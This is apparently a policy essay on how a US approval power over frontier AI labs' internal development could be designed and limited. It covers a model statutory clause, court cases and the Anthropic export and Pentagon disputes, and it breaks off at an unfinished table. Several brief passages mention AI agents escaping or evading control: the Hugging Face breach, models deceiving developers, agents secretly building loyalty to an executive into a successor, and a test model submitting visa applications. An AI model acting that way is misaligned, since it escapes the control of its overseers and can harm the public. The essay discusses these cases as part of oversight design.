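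Capability tests may work worst for automated research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as influencing when companies develop AI above a specified level of capability, so its tentative proposals depend on being able to measure that level. Tests also can't settle whether a company may start training a model, because the model doesn't exist yet.

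Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. The law would cover companies that, for example, spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing power. They count five to ten American firms that build frontier systems. The United States already regulates banks and insurers this way, partly because their products change too fast for product rules. The approach could also address dangers that no single model creates, such as the theft of research secrets or an insider sabotaging a safety system.

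Ball and Ramakrishnan make a good case for using spending to decide which companies to regulate. They deliberately leave open how strict the requirements should be, which is where the danger of state control lies. A power to supervise a whole company is closer to management than a power to check one model. Lawmakers could also choose a spending threshold that covers a company they dislike and exempts its rival.

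An activity trigger depends on what AI systems do inside a company. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, proposes this kind of trigger for slowing automated AI research. Its plan calls for specifying which automated activities pose severe risks and setting thresholds for them. The government would act only if a company crossed a threshold, by encouraging it to move staff and computing power to safety research or to spreading existing AI more widely. People who disagree about how far automation will go could therefore still agree on the rule.

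IFP leaves open which activities should count. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests measuring three things: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. All three depend on company records, so a lab could lower its numbers by describing an AI-led project as human-led. Outside evaluators with access to the records would make this harder. Under an internal gate, a company's spending could determine whether it has to ask for permission, and its activities could determine what it has to ask about.

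### Grounds and evidence

A list of permitted grounds for refusal stops officials from rejecting a company because of its politics, its customers or its criticism of the government. Two weeks after the June order, Dean Ball described the lack of such a list in FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026), complaining that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model approved. The most basic reform is therefore to publish the requirements before enforcing them.

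Anthropic's proposed ban on the agency using its own risk assessment goes further, because officials would need the company or its evaluator to find a danger before they could block a model. But an official who wanted to block a model could keep rejecting favourable reports, by calling the evaluator unqualified or deciding that it had too little time, until some evaluator found a danger. Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random, mainly to stop companies from picking lenient ones. This would also make it harder for officials to pick hostile ones, unless they could manipulate the ratings. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring the agency to decide whether an evaluator is qualified before the evaluation begins.

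The law must also specify what evidence officials need and who gets to see it. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, had unusual access when it assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying the evidence could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and identify the important redactions. An approval system with a similar arrangement would protect a company's secrets, but the public couldn't check whether officials had good reasons for refusing or approving.

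METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. When evidence is that unclear, the burden of proof largely determines the outcome. Officials can refuse almost anything if the company has to prove that its system is safe, but they may have to approve almost everything if they have to prove that it is dangerous. It seems better to split the burden. The company can reasonably be asked to prove things it controls, such as whether its agents can reach the internet, while the agency should have to prove a prediction of catastrophe.

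### Remedies and deadlines

A list of remedies stops an official from using a safety fault to obtain shares or a board seat, but the list has to be narrow as well as complete. One remedy in Anthropic's framework would allow a violation involving one model to block the deployment of all further covered models until the company corrects it. That gives the agency a lot of leverage if it also decides what counts as a correction. The agency would have less leverage if it could stop only the faulty activity.

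IFP's plan shows that even a mild remedy can come close to managing a company. A company might rather move its chips and researchers to other work than leave them idle, but someone has to choose that work. IFP proposes incentives, not orders, and asks whether the government should influence the choice at all. If the same agency also approved the company's research, the company might treat the agency's suggestions as instructions. An order to stop is harsher, but it leaves the company free to choose what to do instead.

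A decision deadline can prevent endless delay, but officials can get around it by declaring the application incomplete or repeatedly asking for more information. Chinese regulators withheld approval in a similar way, by not completing registrations. The law could allow only one request for information and limit how many days it adds to the deadline.

A fixed waiting period needs no decision from a reviewer. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new advanced model to help build its successors, although he recommended 60 to 90 days. If a law set the same wait for every company and nobody could change it, officials would have nothing to bargain with. But a dangerous model could start work as soon as the wait ended. Anthropic's version also exempts safety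 and security research, as Parekh points out. Some safety research also makes models more capable, so someone would have to decide which projects qualify, and that person would have some power over the company.

### Side deals and secrets

A ban on unrelated conditions is meant to prevent hold-up. Under Anthropic's framework, no company could gain or lose on grounds unrelated to its model's evaluation record or dangerous capabilities. The ban should also stop officials from accepting favours that a nervous company offers before anyone asks. But an official could get around the ban with a phone call that leaves no record. Congress could require officials to log their contacts with applicants and could make any side deal void, but a company that expects to apply again might keep its promise anyway.

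Officials could also threaten the company with a different law. The June order relied on export controls, which a narrow approval law would not change. Congress could bar officials from using other powers against internal AI work for reasons that the approval law excludes. It would probably still want exceptions for espionage and real exports, and officials could then try to argue that a dispute falls under one of them.

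Limits on information address the danger that a reviewer will start using the models it reviews. Anthropic would forbid evaluators to copy, keep or disclose confidential information. It also hopes that a government agency will eventually be able to do the evaluators' work, but its section on evaluation doesn't rule out that agency passing a model on to the military or the intelligence services, which might well want it. Just Security quotes a June 2026 memorandum that told the national security agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system American forces depend on.

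A rule against copying the model would help, as would testing it on the company's own computers and logging every use. But officials would still know what they had learned. A reviewer who saw an impressive hacking model might mention it to a colleague at the Pentagon, who could then order it through normal procurement without using the reviewer's access. The law could punish the disclosure, but proving it would be difficult.

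### A model clause

The draft below applies these limits to one activity, AI agents that run training experiments. The numbers are illustrative.

1. **Coverage.** This law applies to companies that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous year.
2. **Trigger.** A company must notify the agency before AI agents start training runs without a person approving each run, if the agents will use more than 10% of its research computing power. The company's notice must state the maximum number of agents, their computing power, and the tools and systems they can use. One notice covers six months of work within those limits.
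3. **Grounds.** The agency may object only if:
   - (a) the company has not shown that the agents will stay within the systems named in the notice;
   - (b) the company has not shown that its staff can monitor the agents and stop all of them within ten minutes; or
   - (c) the agency shows, from an independent evaluation, that the work poses a significant risk of a biological attack, a major cyberattack or loss of control.
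4. **Evidence.** The agency must explain its objection in writing, use tests that it published before the notice, and show its evidence to the company.
5. **Remedies.** An objection stops only the faulty work, and only until the company fixes the fault. The agency may not choose the company's projects, staff or customers, or take its shares or property.
6. **Deadline.** The company may start after 14 days unless the agency has objected. The agency may ask for more information once, which adds no more than seven days.
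7. **Unrelated conditions.** Officials may not request or accept anything that is not needed to fix a listed fault. Any promise of that kind is void.
8. **Information.** Reviewers may not copy a model. Officials may use what they learn only to enforce this law.

### Five thousand agents

Suppose a company wants 5,000 AI agents to choose, code and launch the training experiments for its next model, using 30% of its research computing power. Until now, a researcher has approved each run.

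A computing threshold of $10^{26}$ operations might miss the project. If each agent runs one experiment a day with $10^{21}$ operations, each experiment uses a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. Together the agents use $5 \times 10^{24}$ operations a day, which would reach the threshold on day 20 only if the law adds separate experiments together. The draft clause requires notice before the project starts, because the agents need no approval for each run and will use more than 10% of the research computing power.

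The reviewers find that the agents share a password for internet access. They also find that staff can switch off any one agent but not all 5,000 at once. The agency objects on day 12 under grounds (a) and (b). The company removes the internet access, builds a single off switch for all the agents and sends a new notice. If the agency then takes another 14 days, the company will have waited 26 days plus the time for repairs, so the law should probably set a shorter deadline for checking a repair.

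Suppose the official in charge also asks the company to lend 1,000 agents to a project that looks for flaws in government software. Paragraph 7 forbids this, however useful the project might be. An official determined to obstruct the company could more easily use ground (b), because "monitor" could mean reading a daily summary or checking every action. Checking every action might be impossible with 5,000 agents. The agency's published tests would have to define the word before the company applied.

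More seriously, the clause doesn't let the agency object to speed alone. Once the company has fixed both faults, the agency must let the work begin unless it can show a significant risk of catastrophe, even if the agents might make the company's research ten times as fast. Yet the speed of automated research was one of the main reasons for wanting an internal gate. Lawmakers could address speed with a fixed waiting period or a limit tied to a measured capability, as Amodei proposes, because officials who could object simply that work was "too fast" could block any successful project.

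### Dangers that nobody listed

A list of risks narrow enough to bind officials may leave out a danger that emerges later. Executive Order 14409 covers models only for their cyber capabilities, so a model that could help design a virus but was poor at hacking would fall outside the review. Anthropic's June list is longer, but it might not have covered the Hugging Face breach that summer. Its definition of a reportable loss of control requires death or injury, and the breach hurt nobody. OpenAI might have had to report the breach under another heading, for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

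Lawmakers can partly avoid this problem by listing failures of control instead of particular dangers. Grounds (a) and (b) don't require anyone to predict what escaped agents would do, so they would also apply to an unforeseen kind of attack, as long as it depended on the agents getting out or on staff being unable to stop them. They would do much less against harm that the company's leaders intended, such as agents that secretly build loyalty to an executive into the next model.

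Another reply is to add a short emergency power. Anthropic suggests that an agency facing an imminent catastrophe could immediately impose a restriction that would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Congress could extend this power to unlisted dangers and allow a stop of ten days, for example. Ten days is still long enough to put real pressure on a company, since the June order lasted only eighteen. The law should therefore bar officials from using the same grounds to renew a stop.

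Congress could also require companies to disclose much more than they need permission for. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed in October 2026 that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. Officials who only receive reports can't demand something from a company in exchange for permission to continue, although they could still leak its secrets or threaten it with an investigation. Disclosure can't stop dangerous work, but Congress can require it broadly because it gives officials less power to abuse. A company might have to report all of its automated research but need permission only for the projects that meet the trigger.

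The reports could show Congress which grounds to add. That works for dangers that develop slowly, but Amodei points out that Congress can take several years to act. The agency could add grounds faster by itself, but it would then be expanding its own power. Congress could instead let the agency propose new grounds and commit itself to voting on each one within 30 days. If AI research speeds up as much as some labs expect, even 30 days might be too long. Lawmakers would then have to choose between trusting officials with a broader emergency power and accepting that some dangerous work will go ahead.

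## Who should hold the approval power?

Even a narrow law leaves some judgement to the people who apply it. In the example of the 5,000 agents, somebody has to decide whether a company's staff can monitor them all, and the answer could depend on who that person works for. Congress could give the approval power to an intelligence or defence agency, a civilian department, an independent commission or licensed private assessors. It could also require several bodies to agree.

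### The American arrangement in late 2026

By late 2026 Congress had not given anyone the power to approve AI models, but several offices had acquired parts of it. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA decided which models the voluntary review covered. The Commerce Department held the export-control powers behind the June order and housed CAISI, the federal testing centre.

By October the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, puts its budget at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs. Sexton's higher figure of $15 million hardly changes the comparison.

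The centre was also growing closer to the White House. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to TechNews (2026), a Taiwanese news site. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move there and answer to the president's science and cyber advisers. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited those two advisers to help manage the centre. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that a White House office had begun receiving informal reports from the centre's staff, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. These accounts rest largely on unnamed officials, and closer coordination could be innocent, but informal reporting makes it hard to find out later who told the testers what.

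On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted a charter on 15 October that gave it 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027.

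So far the task force has produced mostly warnings and deadlines. At its first meeting it commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers but discussed no new laws or rules. Its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, and its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports of such incidents. A news item from the software vendor Emergent, *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, says the task force later urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report incidents. In December the task force and the companies agreed on the deadlines for safety teams and auditors.

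Michael is building the system through which labs will report breaches and jailbreaks. A lab may therefore have to describe its worst failures to the Pentagon, which buys AI models and was sued by Anthropic earlier in the year. The offices can check one another's work, but Trump can dismiss Clayton, Lutnick, the NSA's director and everyone else at the top of this arrangement, so no office can resist him for long.

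### Comparing the five

The table gives a rough comparison of the five possible holders under the law as it stood in late 2026.

| Holder | Technical skill | Access to secrets | Speed | Exposure to the president | Exposure to the companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence or defence agency | Strong on hacking, patchier elsewhere | Best | Fast, but can stall unseen | High | Low, though it wants the models |
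| Civilian department | Thin at present budgets | Needs help from other agencies | Depends on staffing | High | Moderate |
| Independent commission | Would have to hire from scratch | Needs help from other agencies | Slow, because members vote | High since June 2026, with some friction | Moderate |
| Licensed private assessors | Probably the best outside the labs | Limited by security clearances | Fast, if there are enough of them | Lower, unless officials control the licences | High if the company pays |
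| Several bodies that must agree | Combined | Good if one has clearance | Slow, unless silence counts as consent | Lower only if the president can't direct them all | Depends on whether one can block alone |

An intelligence agency is the obvious choice for judging whether a model can break into a power grid. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) accepts that classified intelligence and weapons expertise are government assets. But they are hard to share with civilian testers, because the necessary clearances and data channels don't yet exist in usable form.

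In *Locked Down*, the policy writer Anton Leicht expects that once the NSA sees every model first, it will discover that it can delay a release without formally objecting, by running the tests slowly. Secrecy then strengthens the agency's position, since outsiders can't challenge its claim that only it has the necessary expertise. The prediction is plausible but untested, because the review is new and its records are secret. The government could use the NSA's knowledge without giving it the decision by having it supply tests and threat information to a civilian body on which it has no vote.

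A civilian department is easier for Congress and the press to watch, but its head usually handles other matters involving the same companies. In 2026 Lutnick was responsible for the testing centre, the export controls on Anthropic's models and the licences for Nvidia's chips. A company that disagreed with him about one of these might expect worse treatment on another. Staffing is also a problem. Khan points out that a competent tester has to hire people from the labs, and many will later want to go back, so the law needs waiting periods and rules that keep reviewers from handling their former employers' cases.

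Private assessors already have some of the skill that government lacks. After the Hugging Face breach, the research groups Redwood Research and METR examined what had gone wrong at OpenAI, and Leicht thinks many people would have felt much worse about an intelligence agency doing it. The usual weakness of private auditors is that their customers are the companies they audit. A bill from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs would have the government assign the testers, who would check models before release or broad internal use. Officials would need to assign them at random, as Anthropic suggests, so that neither the government nor the company could pick a favourable one.

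The White House has been considering a more industry-friendly version. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may let the leading companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton knows this model from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises a private body that polices stockbrokers. That body has thousands of member firms, but there are only about half a dozen AI labs, so the largest could dominate. In either version, a government agency would probably need to have final authority, because courts have been wary of letting private bodies regulate other private parties unsupervised.

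### *Trump v. Slaughter*

For most of the past century, the standard protection against presidential pressure was an independent commission. The FTC, for example, has five commissioners who serve seven-year terms, longer than a president's, and no more than three can belong to one party. The president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Some agencies also have their own funding, so neither Congress nor the White House can punish them through the yearly budget.

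The other protections depended on the rule that commissioners could be removed only for cause, because a fixed term means little if the president can end it early. In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He cited none of the causes in the law and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the limit on removal was unconstitutional. It also overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected commissions like the FTC.

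Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president alone. Officers who use that power on the president's behalf must therefore answer to the president, he argued, and they do so only if the president can fire them. The majority also doubted that independence frees agencies from politics, saying it often just makes them more obedient to Congress. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution has no general provision on removal, and that the decision upset an arrangement dating from 1887.

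The ruling formally covers only the FTC, but it would be hard to design an AI approval commission that its reasoning would not apply to. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes the Court's test, under which an agency exercises executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". Forbidding a lab to start a training run fits that description almost exactly.

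The Federal Reserve is the known exception. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted five to four against letting Trump remove a Federal Reserve governor while the case continued. DLA Piper (2026) explains that the majority placed the Federal Reserve among bodies that don't exercise executive power. The majority relied on a history going back to the first national banks, and no AI regulator could claim anything similar. Even this exception may not be secure, because Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote, in a passage quoted by Talking Points Memo, that the Federal Reserve ruling was in "serious tension" with *Slaughter*.

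There is a democratic case for presidential control of an AI regulator. If the regulator makes a terrible decision, the president is clearly responsible and voters can blame him or her. The argument is much weaker when the regulator refuses to approve internal AI work, because voters would rarely hear about it.

### What is left of independence

A president can now probably fire the members of an AI commission at will, but replacing them is harder. The Senate must confirm new members, and the law that lets a president fill many vacancies with acting officials doesn't cover members of independent commissions. A president who fired every member could therefore need months to fill the commission with allies.

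The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could build on this by requiring a quorum, a minimum number of members who must be present before the commission acts. Congress could also require more than a bare majority of votes, so that at least one member from the other party has to agree. The Supreme Court has never questioned general rules of procedure, such as a duty to consult the public or explain a decision.

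The effect of a quorum depends on what happens when the commission can't act. Suppose an AI commission has five members and needs four votes for any decision, and the president fires both members from the other party. If companies need prior approval, the remaining three can't approve anything, and every lab must stop. The president could then offer to fill the seats once the labs became more cooperative. If companies may proceed unless the commission objects by a deadline, the same firings leave it unable to block anything. A four-vote rule is therefore useful against state control under an objection system, but dangerous if companies need prior approval. Neither outcome would appeal to someone worried mainly about unsafe AI.

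Giving an agency its own budget helps less than it used to. Separate funding protects the agency from outsiders who want to cut off its money, but not from its own head. Kornbluh recommends such funding, following Senator Elizabeth Warren's insistence on it for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. But in February 2025 an acting director chosen by Trump told the Bureau's staff to stop most of their work and declined its next instalment of funding.

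Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority in *Slaughter*, warned that Congress can take power back from an agency but might need a two-thirds majority in both houses to do it, because the president would probably veto the bill. Lawmakers therefore have far more influence over an approval power before they create it, and can't safely plan to give an agency broad authority now and trim it later.

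### An evaluator that can't block

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published ten days before the June order against Anthropic, would give the evaluator, CAISI, no power to block a model's release. The proposal would make CAISI permanent, with its director reporting to the Commerce Secretary or another senior Cabinet official. Once CAISI had enough staff, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes, but the company would make the final decision and publish the findings along with its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty.

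The proposal would treat internal work more lightly, with disclosure and testing but no approval requirement. Private assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine the largest developers' internal deployments, their security, and their progress towards AI that improves itself. They would report the results to CAISI, which would advise policymakers.

Khan argues that a review isn't really an approval process if the evaluator can't withhold permission. Publicity and the threat of lawsuits may be enough for most risks, but a lawsuit can't undo a catastrophe. The deadline weakens the rule further, because a model can go ahead if its evaluation is late, which is most likely when the evaluator is busiest. Khan would match CAISI's funding to the number of evaluations or give it a limited extension when it runs late. A draft House bill implies about $100 million a year, several times CAISI's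 present budget, though scarce experts and classified computers would use up much of that.

The critique also questions who would do the testing. Governments usually turn to certified private assessors when there are too many cases for officials to handle. There are only roughly five frontier labs, so officials could do the testing themselves, perhaps sooner and with less risk of regulatory capture. Khan thinks industry's deepest influence would come through the measurements. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with the labs to develop measures of self-improvement, using data that the labs supply. If a neutral law relied on benchmarks that industry had shaped, industry would in effect set its own rules.

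Khan is right about safety, and concedes that OpenAI's design has the merit of not letting a single government censor block a company's release. But the design protects companies from the state less than it seems to. Under the blueprint, the evaluator could report to the Commerce Secretary, who can already stop a model with an export-control letter. The Secretary could use an unfavourable report as the basis for such a letter the same day, even though the evaluator has no power to block a release. If Congress wants the evaluator to remain advisory, it should put it in a different department from the one that controls exports, or forbid the use of its findings in export-control decisions.

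### Leicht's case for dispersal, and Kornbluh's

Leicht assumes that governments will take more control of AI whatever critics say, because the risks are real and officials won't tolerate them. He proposes three ways to keep that control from concentrating in one place. Within the executive branch, civilian agencies should stay involved so that the intelligence agencies don't end up with all of it. Congress should pass a modest law soon, because laws written in a panic tend to give the executive more power, as the PATRIOT Act did after the September 11 attacks. Outside government, independent evaluators should grow quickly enough to become better at testing than the NSA, which would undercut the claim that only a security agency can do the job.

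Leicht also suggests separating the power to investigate from the power to give orders. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, can demand evidence but has no direct power to regulate. A similar body for AI could establish why a lab's agents had escaped, but could not bargain over the lab's next model. Leicht would prefer that outside groups hold these investigative powers.

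Leicht acknowledges that spreading power in this way wouldn't stop a determined president. He is relying on many officials' reluctance to take responsibility for every strange new AI risk, which would make them glad to leave some of it to others. That reluctance did not prevent the June order against Anthropic.

Karen Kornbluh, a former American ambassador to the OECD, has the opposite worry, that regulators will do too little. Her proposal of 30 November calls for an expert agency like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, with its own funding. Because the president can now fire such an agency's leaders, she wants Congress to write specific duties and deadlines into the law, with default rules that take effect if the agency misses a deadline. Congress used this method to regulate hazardous waste. Companies would have to show that their models meet safety standards, independent testers would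 verify this, and citizens and state attorneys general could sue to enforce federal rules.

OpenAI and Kornbluh both propose deadlines, but a model is released if OpenAI's evaluator runs late, whereas a rule takes effect if Kornbluh's agency does. The two deadlines could coexist, since OpenAI's applies to a particular model and Kornbluh's to the standards for all models. An automatic rule also gives a president less to bargain with, because he or she can no longer spare a favoured company by doing nothing.

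Kornbluh's other safeguard is that the president can't fire a state official. OpenAI's blueprint would remove much of that protection by having federal law override state laws on the same frontier risks. A single rulebook would be simpler for companies but would leave them with one overseer. But a governor or attorney general may have political aims too. Kornbluh describes an expert report for California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that proposes letting the state order the shutdown of a dangerous model. Adding an official who can stop the work guards against a lax federal regulator, but it also gives a lab one more person to placate.

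### Two approvals or two refusals

Requiring several bodies to agree can make it easier or harder to block a company's work, depending on whether they must agree to approve it or to block it. If the company needs approval from two bodies, either one can block the work alone. If both must refuse, one body's objection isn't enough to stop it.

Suppose two bodies decide independently, and each objects to 10% of safe projects and 80% of dangerous ones. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any two bodies that sometimes make mistakes.

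| Rule | Safe projects blocked | Dangerous projects blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides | 10% | 80% |
| The company needs two approvals | 19% | 96% |
| Blocking needs two refusals | 1% | 64% |

If a project needs approval from both bodies, a safe one goes ahead $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$ of the time. If it takes two refusals to block a project, a safe one is blocked only when both bodies wrongly refuse it, which happens $0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$ of the time. But more than a third of dangerous projects then go ahead, because one body's error is enough to let them through.

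Requiring two bodies to refuse before a release is blocked also makes hold-up less profitable. In the earlier example, an official who could delay a release for 14 days had leverage worth up to $560 million. If a second body must also object, and the company thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that it will, the threat is worth up to $56 million. Requiring both bodies to approve a release makes hold-up more profitable, because each can make its own demands.

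All this depends on the two bodies deciding separately. If the president can tell both what to do, they behave like one body under either rule. After *Slaughter*, requiring both Commerce and a new AI commission to object might offer little protection against the White House, although it would still catch honest mistakes. Congress can't cast the second vote either, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that it may not give itself a veto over individual executive decisions.

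The most practical second body is probably an outside evaluator, chosen at random from a list of qualified candidates. An agency could block a project only if the evaluator had also found a serious danger, much as in the strictest version of Anthropic's framework. The president couldn't fire the evaluator, and the company couldn't choose it. To recover some of the lost safety, the law could let either body impose a single short pause, such as five days, and require both to agree to anything longer.

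Requiring two approvals makes more sense for requests from the government. If an agency wants to pass a lab's unreleased model to the military, the main danger is wrongly approving the transfer, so the law could require consent from both the civilian regulator and the outside evaluator.

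## Would courts stop an approval power from being abused?

A president who can fire everyone at the top of an AI regulator still can't fire federal judges, who can examine official decisions and set them aside. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon tested this power, called judicial review, and two federal courts reached nearly opposite conclusions within a month of each other.

### What a court can examine

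A company that challenges a refusal can ask a judge to look at five things. Each is harder to check when officials cite national security.

| What the judge examines | How national security weakens the check | The order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Security laws are broad, and some limit who can sue and on what grounds | Commerce relied on export law, which had never covered the use of an AI model |
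| Procedure | Urgency can excuse officials from giving notice or hearing the company first | A private letter took effect at once |
| Evidence | Judges defer to official predictions, and some evidence is secret | Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence |
| Motive | Judges hesitate to call a security reason a pretext | The Pentagon was feuding with Anthropic, but officials soon held back an OpenAI model too |
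| Constitutional rights | A strong enough security interest can outweigh them | A customer sued, but no judge ruled |

### Was access to Fable 5 an export?

Before June, the Commerce Department's is-informed letters usually concerned specific buyers who might be involved in weapons of mass destruction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the June letter to Anthropic unprecedented.

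The letter cited two provisions, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds problems with both. The first is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter covered foreign nationals from all countries and named no military-intelligence use. The second, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It fits better, but it still applies only if giving someone access to a model counts as exporting it.

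The deemed export rule, which covers foreign nationals inside the United States, applies only to a "release" of technology or source code. A customer who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

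The government's best reply is that a rival can train a copy of a model on its answers to a huge number of questions, a method called distillation. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese labs do this. But the rule on releases inside the United States excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. If object code doesn't count as a release despite this, it is hard to see why a chatbot's answers should count as one because of distillation.

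Rozenshtein suggests the government could instead treat particular answers, such as information needed to develop hacking tools, as controlled technology. But the letter restricted whole models, so the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't filter out the dangerous answers. He also notes that in January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests many lawmakers thought the existing law didn't cover it.

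The order's legal basis was therefore strongest for foreign employees who handled the weights, and much weaker for customers and for foreign engineers who only queried the model at work.

Even so, Anthropic might have lost in court. The Export Control Reform Act exempts export decisions from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that lets judges strike down arbitrary or badly reasoned decisions. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or had no legal power to act. The second argument rarely succeeds, and the Supreme Court compared it to a "Hail Mary pass" in a 2025 case about nuclear waste. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that argument from Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile maker on an export blacklist, because the company couldn't show that officials had broken a clear and mandatory limit in the law. The government's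 reading of the word "export", if debatable, might survive that test even if a judge thought another reading was better.

### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

The challenge to the June order came from an Anthropic customer, the American legal software company Legion LegalTech, which sued on 23 June. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and needed the model to build and run its platform. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against enforcing it. One of its arguments was that the model's answers are "informational materials", which the president's emergency economic powers can't restrict.

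No judge ruled on the dispute. Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, 18 days after imposing it, and Legion dropped the case once it could use the model again. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*), a question that is still open.

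Even a fast court would have ruled too late to help Legion. Anthropic won its first ruling against the Pentagon 17 days after suing, which is quick for a federal court. At that speed, Legion would have had a decision on 10 July, ten days after the restrictions ended. If Anthropic had sued on the evening it received the June letter, it would have had a decision on 29 June, one day before the restrictions ended.

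Courts generally decide only live disputes, so an official can avoid a ruling by withdrawing an order. In an appeal against the State Department, the D.C. Circuit (2007) also vacated the lower court's opinion after the dispute had ended. A judge can still hear a case if the government seems likely to repeat the action, but a company that has its product back may see little reason to pay for further litigation.

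Requiring approval for internal AI development would make such lawsuits rarer, since an internal model has no customers who could sue. Only the lab and perhaps some of its staff would have a clear right to go to court, and the lab might hesitate to sue officials whose approval it would need again.

### The Pentagon's label

*Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the longest court fight over government power and AI began with a contract. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for this work had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

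In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It said Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law didn't address. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

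Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, based on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating the contract. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

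The Pentagon used two laws, so the dispute went to two courts. A 2010 law lets the Defense Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems. A 2018 law covers government purchases of information technology more widely, and only the D.C. Circuit can review decisions under it. Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the 2018 exclusion while it considered the case. The court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering with military technology during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge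 Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fitted the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

The table sets Lin's August ruling beside the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
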